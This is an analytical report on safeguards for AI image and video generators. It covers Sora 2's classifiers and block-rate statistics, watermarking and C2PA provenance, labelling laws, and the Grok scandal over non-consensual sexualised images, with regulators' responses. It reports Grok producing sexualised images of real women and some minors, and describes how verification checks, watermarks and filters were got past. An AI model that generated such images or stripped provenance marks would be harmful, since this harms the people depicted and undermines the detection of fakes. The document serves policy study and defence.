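OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and required people to opt in before users could put them in a video. A user could create a "cameo" by recording their face and voice, and choose who could use it. They could later withdraw permission and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. According to the system card, OpenAI blocked videos of all other real people, including public figures.

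The safeguards worked in several steps:

1. Classifiers checked the text and any uploaded image, and could stop the request before the model made anything.
2. After the model had made the video, other classifiers examined its frames, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene.
3. A reasoning monitor, a model trained to apply OpenAI's content rules to text and images together, looked for violations that the first check had missed.
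4. If the video showed a real person, further classifiers looked for nudity, graphic violence and possible fraud.

OpenAI applied stricter limits to users it thought might be under 18, and to what appeared in the app's public feed.

The system depended on checking that the person who recorded a cameo was who they claimed to be. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it got past this check within a day of the launch. People who shared their cameos could also appear in scenes they had not specifically approved. Altman let anybody use his, and one popular video looked like security footage of him stealing computer chips from a shop. Within a week OpenAI let people add restrictions, such as keeping their cameo out of political videos.

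### What a block rate of 98.40% means

OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards blocked 98.40% of nudity and sexual content that used a person's likeness. If people made a million attempts like those in the test, the number that got through would be:

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.984) = 16,000

Each missed case could be a sexual video of a real person. For sexual content without a likeness, the block rate was 96.04%, which would let through 39,600 per million. Content with a likeness also had a lower over-refusal rate, at 2.4% compared with 3.8%. A tighter threshold alone would normally raise both the block rate and the over-refusal rate, so OpenAI may have had better classifiers for these cases, or easier test examples.

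The figure of 16,000 is less precise than it looks, because the card does not give the number of examples in this category. If there were 250, the safeguards missed four. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5,000 to 40,000 per million.

A larger sample would not make the test a forecast of real use. OpenAI's red teamers wrote the prompts to defeat the safeguards, while most users never try. The rate therefore cannot show how many harmful videos people will make, which also depends on how many attempt it. The kind of prompt matters too, as OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o image generator show. It ran the same safeguards on three sets of prompts:

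| Source of the prompts | Score for avoiding prohibited images | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Prompts written by a program | 97.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 93.2% | 0.7% |

The safeguards refused far fewer harmless requests in the realistic scenarios than with the red teamers' prompts, but they also let through more than twice the share of prohibited images. OpenAI did not explain this. Perhaps ordinary wording gives a filter fewer warning signs than a deliberate attack does. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 states that results from such hostile prompts do not represent everyday traffic.

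Real users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.984^50 ≈ 0.55

A person learns from each refusal and can copy wording that worked for others, so attempts are not really independent. But a developer can suspend an account that keeps trying, which a test of single prompts does not measure.

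In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that were already circulating. Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of them, including fake footage of an election official destroying ballots. OpenAI had reported a block rate of 95.52% for prohibited political persuasion. Both figures can be right, because a false news clip does not necessarily count as political persuasion under OpenAI's rules.

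### Less detail about the testing

The Sora 2 system card has less detail than the first Sora's on how the testing was done, but more on the results.

| | OpenAI's card for the first Sora, December 2024 | Card for Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | 20 named people and one company, in nine countries | Members of OpenAI's red-team network, with no names or number |
| Dates of the product testing | September to December 2024 | Not given |
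| Amount of testing | More than 15,000 generations | "Thousands" of hostile prompts |
| Size of each test | About 200, 500 or 5,000 examples | Not given |
| Weaknesses found | Several, with the kind of prompt or tool involved | Only the subjects that red teamers tested |
| Harmless material wrongly blocked | For two classifiers | For all six categories |

The over-refusal figures are an improvement because they show how often ordinary users have harmless requests blocked. But the Sora 2 card omits how long the testers had, although shorter tests had been the main complaint about OpenAI that spring. Readers also cannot tell from the two cards whether Sora 2 was safer. The block rates for sexual content are similar, but OpenAI measured them on different prompts.

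### King, Cranston and the copyrighted characters

The rule against depicting public figures did not cover the dead. Users soon filled the feed with videos of Robin Williams, Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead public figures. Some of the clips of King were racist, including one that showed him making monkey noises during a speech. Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. American law gives such families uneven help, because it does not recognise libel of the dead and rights over a dead person's likeness differ from state to state.

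On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request. In a joint announcement with the estate, it gave the disrespectful videos as the reason. OpenAI said that people have a free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but that families should have the final say, and it let representatives of other recently dead public figures opt out. No safety test based on the launch rules would have caught the problem, because those rules allowed videos of King.

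Videos also appeared with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed to a cameo. On 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards, in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. In this case the rule already prohibited the videos, and OpenAI had to enforce it better.

OpenAI had also launched Sora 2 with an opt-out for copyright, so users could put film and game characters in their videos unless the owner objected. Three days later Altman promised owners more detailed control, similar to the opt-in for likenesses. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, demanded action on 6 October, after Altman's post, so its statement did not cause this first change. The most likely explanation is the threat of legal action, because the studios had obvious grounds to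 sue from the first day and the change came too quickly for OpenAI to have learned much from ordinary use.

OpenAI later renamed its "cameo" feature "characters" because of a court order, and the change did not make anyone safer. Cameo, a company that sells personal video messages from celebrities, had sued over its trademark, and in November a judge temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name.

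Public Citizen, an American consumer group, demanded on 11 November that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. It accused the company of repeatedly rushing out products without adequate safeguards, and warned of harm to elections and to women whom users targeted with degrading videos. OpenAI did not withdraw Sora 2. Public Citizen was asking for far more than those whose complaints had succeeded, and had less power to insist on it. The successful complaints each asked for a specific restriction, and came from people who could sue OpenAI or damage its relations with Hollywood.

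### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Four months later OpenAI closed Sora anyway. It announced the decision on 24 March 2026, shut the app on 26 April and ended developers' access on 24 September. OpenAI gave no specific reason in its closing notice. Press reports attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power, high costs and a shift towards products for businesses.

Those reports said that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, and that its users had peaked at around a million before falling below 500,000. With so few users, the service would have cost at least $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of the basic ChatGPT subscription. These are outside estimates, but even half that cost would have been hard to recover.

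The dates also make public pressure an unlikely cause of the closure. Complaints were loudest in October and November. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, so the dispute with the studios was giving way to commercial deals. The closure ended the Disney partnership. OpenAI was also relaxing its rules on likenesses, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were retreating from criticism over fake videos of real people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published the day before the company announced the closure, explained that users could now animate photographs of family and friends after declaring that everyone shown had consented.

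Pressure might have contributed indirectly to Sora's closure if the restrictions on famous characters made the app less fun and drove users away. But users may have left because the novelty wore off, and no published figures separate the two effects. In November 2026, DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」*, a Chinese commentary on the industry, reported that OpenAI seemed to be preparing to restart Sora. If it does, cost and priorities will look like an even better explanation for the closure.

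### How C2PA metadata works

OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to Sora's videos, put a visible, moving watermark on downloaded videos, and kept internal tools for tracing a clip back to Sora. Developers combine these methods because each fails in different circumstances.

C2PA metadata works like a signed label:

1. When the generator finishes a file, its software writes a short record of which tool made the file and that AI was involved.
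2. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the picture or video and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with the developer's secret key, then stores the record and signature in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A checking program computes the hash again, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers.

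If somebody changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if they rewrite the record, the signature fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file keeps a history of the changes.

The record is easy to lose, however, because it is metadata stored alongside the picture rather than in it. Screenshots and screen recordings don't copy it, and many websites delete it when they compress an upload. When The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that AI had made it, and only in the video's description. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether AI made a picture, since most genuine pictures have no record either.

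A valid signature confirms who signed the file but not that the scene is real. In September 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a photographer showed that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken.

### Visible and hidden watermarks

Viewers can read a visible watermark without special software. Sora's watermark moved around the frame so that people couldn't simply crop it out, and it often included the creator's name. Within about a week of Sora 2's release, websites were offering to remove it. Removal programs find the watermark in each frame and fill the gap with a guess at what was behind it. This may leave a faint blur, which few people scrolling on a phone would notice. People can also paste a copied watermark onto genuine footage to make viewers think it is fake.

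A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. The best-known example is Google's SynthID, which marks every frame of a video without visibly affecting quality, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Developers of such watermarks usually train two models together. One adds the pattern, and the other learns to find it in images that have been cropped, compressed or recoloured. As a result, the pattern spreads across the image and survives ordinary editing.

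A simplified example shows how the detector decides. Suppose the pattern encodes 64 yes-or-no values, and editing changes some of them. An unmarked picture would match each value by chance half the time, or about 32 in total. If the detector requires 50 matches, it will still recognise a marked picture after editing has changed 14 values, and it will wrongly recognise only about 3.5 in every million unmarked ones. Requiring fewer matches would let the watermark survive heavier editing but would also produce more false alarms. (Google has not published SynthID's exact settings.)

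Deliberate attacks can remove watermarks that survive ordinary editing. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested RivaGAN, a watermark known for its resilience. Conventional attacks removed at most 3% of the marks. Having another AI model redraw the picture removed 93% to 99%, because the redrawn image keeps what a person sees but not the faint pattern underneath. The winners of a watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 removed 95.7% of the marks with little visible damage.

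None of these figures measures SynthID on video, where a detector can combine evidence from many frames. Researchers at the University of Waterloo said in 2025 that their program UnMarker removed about 79% of SynthID watermarks from images, which Google disputed. Hidden watermarks are therefore useful for identifying the large amount of AI content that nobody has tried to disguise, but a determined propagandist can probably remove them.

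Watermarks are also useful only to people who can check them. Google's *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* reported in May 2025 that SynthID had marked more than 10 billion items. The public had no general way to look for the mark at the time. Google let users of its Gemini app check images that November and videos in December. A negative result means only that the detector found no Google watermark, so the clip could still come from a competitor's generator.

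### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Labelling was voluntary for most developers outside China until 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. The article sets separate duties for providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally.

- A provider must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
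- A provider must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can read, using methods that are as effective and robust as is technically feasible.
- A deployer must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.
- A deployer must disclose AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

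The machine-readable mark does not have to be visible. The duty to disclose a deepfake does not cover purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate does not break this law, though they may break others. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed only the marking duty, and only for generators already on sale before 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December to comply. New generators had to mark their output from August, as the original law required, and the duty to disclose deepfakes also started on time.

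The law does not specify a technique, so the European Commission had experts write a voluntary code of practice. In their drafts of December 2025 and March 2026, the experts concluded that no single method was good enough. They asked providers to combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark and to give the public a free way to check for the marks. They also proposed a common European icon for deployers. Companies that follow such a code can more easily show that they comply with the law, but others may use a different method if they can prove that it works.

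### China's and California's rules

China and California have dealt more directly with what happens after somebody uploads a file, the weak point that The Washington Post found.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules apply from | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Hidden mark or metadata | Required | Required | Required for images, audio and video from services with more than a million monthly users |
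| Visible label | Deployers must disclose deepfakes | Required by default for content that could mislead | Providers must offer it as an option |
| Social platforms | No general duty in Article 50 to look for marks | Must check metadata and label confirmed or suspected AI content | Large platforms must show provenance data from January 2027 |
| Public detection tool | Proposed in the draft code | Not a main requirement | Providers must offer one free |

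China's rules are the most complete, since they cover the generator, the platform and the user, and prohibit maliciously removing a label. They also fit a system in which platforms already monitor users' posts on the government's behalf. California's law makes the visible label optional for the user, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it off and rely on viewers not to check the hidden one.

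These laws explain only part of what the largest developers do. Google launched SynthID in August 2023, a month after promising the White House that it would work on watermarks, and OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. Both companies could see that European rules were coming, but they acted more than two years before Article 50 applied. The laws probably matter more for companies that had done little, and for making detection tools public. OpenAI had kept its tools for tracing Sora videos private, and California's requirement of a free public checker gives such companies a reason to share them.

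### The leading video generators in December 2026

Google now has the most popular video generators. Arena (2026), a site where people compare two models' outputs without knowing which model made which, ranked Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash first on 1 December with 1,541 points, ahead of two earlier versions of the same model. Its lead over the second was 27 points, which on the usual scale means that people would prefer its video about 54% of the time:

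1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−27 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.54

The rankings change quickly. On Arena's list of 12 May, a week before Google released the first Gemini Omni Flash, ByteDance was first, Alibaba second and OpenAI fourth. By mid-November ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 were sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was eighth, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reported that Kuaishou, another Chinese company, fully released Kling 4.0 in October and that investors put 19.8 billion yuan into its video business soon afterwards. Others clearly still saw a good market in AI video despite OpenAI's retreat from it.

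Votes on Arena measure which video people prefer, not safety, and the leaders publish less about safety than OpenAI did for Sora 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for the first version, lists automated tests, red teaming by specialists outside the development team and a review before release, but gives no block rate or over-refusal rate. It does report that Google DeepMind held back the model's ability to change what a person says in an existing video while the company worked out how to offer it safely. Such an edit could put false words into genuine footage, which would be harder to recognise than an entirely invented scene. The card doesn't mention any outside demand for the restriction, so the company's own caution seems the best explanation.

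ByteDance discloses less about its models. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article on Seedance 2.0, noted that the company had not revealed the model's architecture, training data or training methods. Soon after the model's first release in February 2026, a fake video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread online, and Disney and other studios threatened legal action. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards, and when it added the model to its editing app CapCut in March, it blocked uploads showing real faces. As with Sora 2, the restrictions followed complaints from people with the means to sue. The company's next model, Seedance 2.5, accepts far more source material, all of which a safeguard has to check for real people's faces and voices. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced that users could supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio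 clips for a single video.

MiniMax H3, the best open model on Arena's December list, scored about 77 points below the leader, or 95% of the leader's score. With that gap, people would prefer its video to the leader's in roughly four comparisons out of ten. As with Stable Diffusion, anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can switch off its safeguards, including any software that adds a watermark.

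## Grok and sexual images of real people, 2025 to 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on the company's own servers, so xAI could have checked every request and picture, unlike the developer of an open model. Grok also answered in public on X, Musk's social network. A user could reply to somebody's photograph, tag Grok and ask it to "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture underneath.

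In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would alter photographs of women to put them in bikinis or lingerie, though it generally refused to show them naked. The practice became a craze in the last days of December, after X gave users a simpler way to alter photographs. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates that feature to 29 December. The Decoder links the flood of images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users went on to ask for transparent clothes, sexual poses, or blood and bruises. Most of their targets were women, and some were children. Grok's users did not need the disguised wording that people had used in 2024 to get fake images of Taylor Swift past Microsoft's filters.

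To use an ordinary undressing site, an abuser has to find it, upload a photograph of a woman, save the result and post it somewhere. On X, an abuser could do all of this with one short reply, and the woman's followers could see the picture. Each reply also showed other users a request that worked. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers thought X gave Grok a built-in distribution system that other AI tools lacked. Many victims told Fortune that they had complained to X but heard nothing, and that the images stayed up.

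### What xAI had published about testing

xAI had published very little about safety tests of its image tools. When it announced Aurora, the image generator behind Grok, in December 2024, it described what the model could draw and edit but not how the company had tested it for misuse. The cards for its Grok 4 language models in 2025 gave scores for refusing harmful text requests, not for refusing to alter photographs of real people. xAI was also not among the ten companies that signed the child-safety principles written with Thorn.

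The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess the serious risks of their services every year and reduce them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although Grok was either part of X or closely tied to it. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. The paper also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

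Grok's written instructions were also lenient. According to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, the highest-priority rules prohibited help with child sexual abuse material, but the instructions also told the model to assume that users meant well. That is a bad rule for photographs, because the model cannot know who is in the picture or whether that person agreed, though it is sensible for an ambiguous medical question.

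An xAI employee could easily have tested Grok by uploading a colleague's photograph, with permission, and asking it to show the colleague in a bikini. Either nobody at xAI tried this or the company accepted the result, and its publications do not show which.

### Counting the images

Several groups measured the problem in January 2026, and later reports often mixed up their figures. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed a sample of images for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics. Reuters counted users' requests. Bloomberg published an estimate by Genevieve Oh, a researcher of social media and deepfakes, in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the total number of sexualized images Grok made on X, as did the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman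 and Thompson, 2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images made by Grok's X account | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Public requests to Grok | 102 attempts to put people in bikinis |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images posted by Grok's X account | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
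| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, 23,338 of them likely to show children |
| Conger and colleagues | From late December | X data | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |

Bouchaud's 53% may include people who already wore little in the original photograph, or who never existed. The figure for young people is also imprecise. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini model judged the ages, and the group can include 18-year-olds, who are adults. Of the roughly 400 images in that group, 30 showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

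Reuters counted 102 requests, and Grok fully complied with at least 21 of them. The count is good evidence that such requests were common that day, but it can't be used to estimate a weekly total because it covers only ten minutes at the height of the craze.

Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour comes from a single day, and other outlets changed it when they repeated it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day, but at the hourly rate the total would be about 160,000. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* changed the date of the measurement to late December. The comparison with specialised sites is ambiguous. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report, says that the other top five sites "averaged 79" such images an hour. heise online's *At times,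 thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* took this as the total for all five, which would put X at 85 times their combined output. If 79 was the average for each site, X produced about 17 times as many as the five together.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate had the best sample, because it drew its images at random from a known total. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the images and that people then checked every image of a child. Without that check, an error rate of just 1% on the other images would have added about 199 false alarms to the 101 real cases. The estimate for all of X follows from those 101:

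101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number for the 11 days could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The centre did not look at the requests behind the images, so it could not separate altered photographs of strangers from pictures of invented people. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) therefore overstates the finding by calling all 3 million images non-consensual. The New York Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women.

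None of these counts covered Grok's own website and app, where the pictures were worse. Wired reported that AI Forensics recovered about 800 items made there, and that almost 10% appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. Search engines had indexed these items, so they were not a random sample, and the 10% does not apply to everything users made.

### What xAI restricted and what still worked

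On 2 January Musk posted laughing emojis under a picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". X said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts responsible, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the blame on users, although Grok's own account was publishing the pictures. News reports quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" that Grok itself had generated in reply to a user.

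On 9 January X stopped Grok's account from posting images in reply to users who didn't pay for a subscription. Everyone could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" button or on Grok's website and app. Users whose requests were refused were shown a link to subscribe, so the restriction could bring in money. It made abusers easier to identify, because they had to give payment details, but it did not stop Grok from making the images.

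On 14 January Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. His statement did not address the main complaint, which was about images of people in bikinis, underwear and transparent clothes. Later that day X announced that it would block altered images of real people in revealing clothing everywhere, and newly generated images of that kind in countries where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

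The measures on X had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The announcement came only on 14 January, so xAI had probably begun tightening the filter earlier, and the subscription rule may have driven away some of the people requesting such images. Grok's website and app still produced far more explicit pictures than X did.

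Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar prompts. The test was small, but it shows that developers could build models that refuse such requests.

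By 19 March xAI had limited Imagine, the image and video tool on Grok's website and app, to paying subscribers. It may have done so out of concern about abuse or because of the cost of generating free pictures and video. The change did nothing to stop subscribers who wanted to undress someone in an image. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit fakes of well-known women still on the platform. Grok has become harder to use for public harassment on X, but xAI has not shown that it reliably refuses to make sexual images of real people.

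### Blocks, investigations and lawsuits

Three countries cut off access to Grok within weeks. Other governments used existing laws on platforms, privacy and crime, which took longer.

| Who acted | First formal step in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January |
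| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January |
| Ofcom, the UK online safety regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Narrowed it on 14 October, no decision |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | Demanded two days later that xAI stop |
| European Commission | Opened a case on 26 January | No decision by 3 December |
| France | Ministers went to prosecutors on 2 January | Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February |
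| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok's sexualised images | Found on 11 June that Grok had violated privacy law |

Malaysia restored access to Grok after X added safeguards, and the Philippines did so after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The blocks quickly gave xAI a reason to negotiate, since it was losing users every day. They also cut off people who used Grok for harmless purposes, and the governments had little time to check what xAI had done. Reuters ran its second round after both countries had restored access.

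Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. Its powers cover X, but according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom found on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, and does not cover every chatbot. Ofcom could therefore examine what Grok posted on X but not everything Grok produced on its own website. Ofcom also announced an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts.

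Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports one concrete result, which was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom found that some accounts whose age X had not checked could still open pornography behind X's age gate, and X fixed this immediately. In October Ofcom paused that part of the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, and said it hoped to give another update before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

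The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. Its Irish counterpart opened one that month, and by 3 March Irish police had 244 investigations involving Grok, about half of them over child sexual abuse material. Data protection law can apply to a developer whose system processes photographs of real people, even if it doesn't run a social network. Canada's commissioner made a finding under the same kind of law in June, but cannot impose fines under it.

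French prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said they would continue without him. Their investigation had begun before the scandal, with allegations about X's algorithms and data, and they later extended it to sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

The Commission's case raises the question of whether a platform can omit its own chatbot from its yearly risk assessment, which X did not address in its risk reports. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle considers the case a test of the whole act and notes that the American administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less strictly.

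In the United States, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating with little government intervention. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had already sued on 15 January over images including one made from a photograph of her as a child. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over altered pictures of themselves, and the city of Baltimore sued xAI under consumer protection law.

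Jess Asato, a British MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, sued xAI in June for misuse of private information, as ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026) reported. Users had made sexualised pictures of her and a video in which an attacker drugs her with chloroform. According to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, her lawyers found an instruction to Grok that placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. They argue that this shows the developers chose Grok's behaviour deliberately.

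Besides damages, Asato wants an order that would make xAI build permanent safeguards, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). The effect of such an order would depend heavily on its wording. xAI might satisfy a narrow one by recognising Asato's face and refusing to alter it, which would not protect anyone else.

### Which pressure changed Grok

The first restriction, on 9 January, came before any country had blocked Grok and before Ofcom had opened its case. By then French ministers had gone to prosecutors, Ofcom had contacted X, and the images had been in the news for more than a week. Public outcry and the threat of official action therefore best explain the restriction, although its link to a subscription suggests that X also saw a chance to sell subscriptions.

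By 14 January Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. X's decision to block some images only where they were illegal strongly suggests that the law influenced it. A company worried mainly about its reputation, or about the women in the pictures, would have had little reason to vary the block by country. California announced its investigation on 14 January, too late to have been a main cause of the decision.

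The formal investigations have been much slower. Eleven months after the scandal, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision, and no lawsuit had produced a published order requiring xAI to rebuild its safeguards. But investigators can demand internal documents and run their own tests, and a court can make a company keep a safeguard after public attention fades. A government that lifts a block in return for a promise can enforce that promise only by threatening another block.

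### Duties to remove images and duties to prevent them

Most laws on intimate imagery deal with what happens after somebody has made a picture.

| Law | What it controls | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Anyone who publishes them | May 2025 |
| The same act | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms | May 2026 |
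| UK Online Safety Act | Keeping illegal images off a service and removing them quickly | Platforms | March 2025 |
| UK criminal offences | Sharing intimate images, including fakes | Individuals | January 2024 |
| UK criminal offences | Creating a fake or asking for one | Individuals | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act ban | Supplying or using AI systems that create such images | Developers and organisations | December 2026 |

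Under the Take It Down Act, a victim has to find the picture and report it. The platform must then make reasonable efforts to find copies and has two days to remove the picture. A popular post can reach millions of people in that time. The act covers only images of exposed intimate parts and sexual acts, so most of the bikini pictures would fall outside it. It doesn't require developers to build filters. In January 2026 the US Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible.

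British law is broader and can cover pictures of people in underwear or see-through clothes, though a bikini is a less certain case. In 2025 Parliament approved an offence of creating a fake intimate image, but the government had not yet brought it into force when the scandal broke. The scandal evidently sped this up, and on 12 January 2026 ministers promised to bring the offence into force. They also repeated a plan to ban "nudify" tools, which are programs made to undress people in photographs. Such a ban would apply to specialised apps but could easily miss a general chatbot that can do the same thing.

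In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Hash lists work well against images that victims have already reported, but Grok could generate new images in seconds that matched no hash on the list.

### The European ban

The EU's new ban applies before anyone shares a picture. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban in mid-January, and BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) reported within days that the Commission was considering it. Negotiators agreed on a text in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

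Less than a year is very fast for a European law. The scandal prompted the ban, but the EU could move this quickly because it was already amending the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, intended mainly to simplify the rules. Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the package in Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw it as a chance to close a gap in the law.

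Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems that companies sell for nudification and those they sell without reasonable safety measures against it. The second rule is more important for products like Grok, because a developer can't escape it by saying that its tool has other uses. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

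The ban's wording may still leave out many of the pictures that prompted it. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban as covering realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. An image of a woman in an ordinary bikini would not clearly fit either description. The limits are not yet settled, because the Commission has published draft guidelines and will take comments until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

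Enforcement is also uncertain. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge the law, but a small site with an anonymous owner has much less to fear from a fine than xAI does. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, a national regulator said that the EU had not yet fully decided how national authorities and the European AI Office would share the work. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta, which help people find such apps, how they keep the apps from spreading.

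### When a safety test is itself a crime

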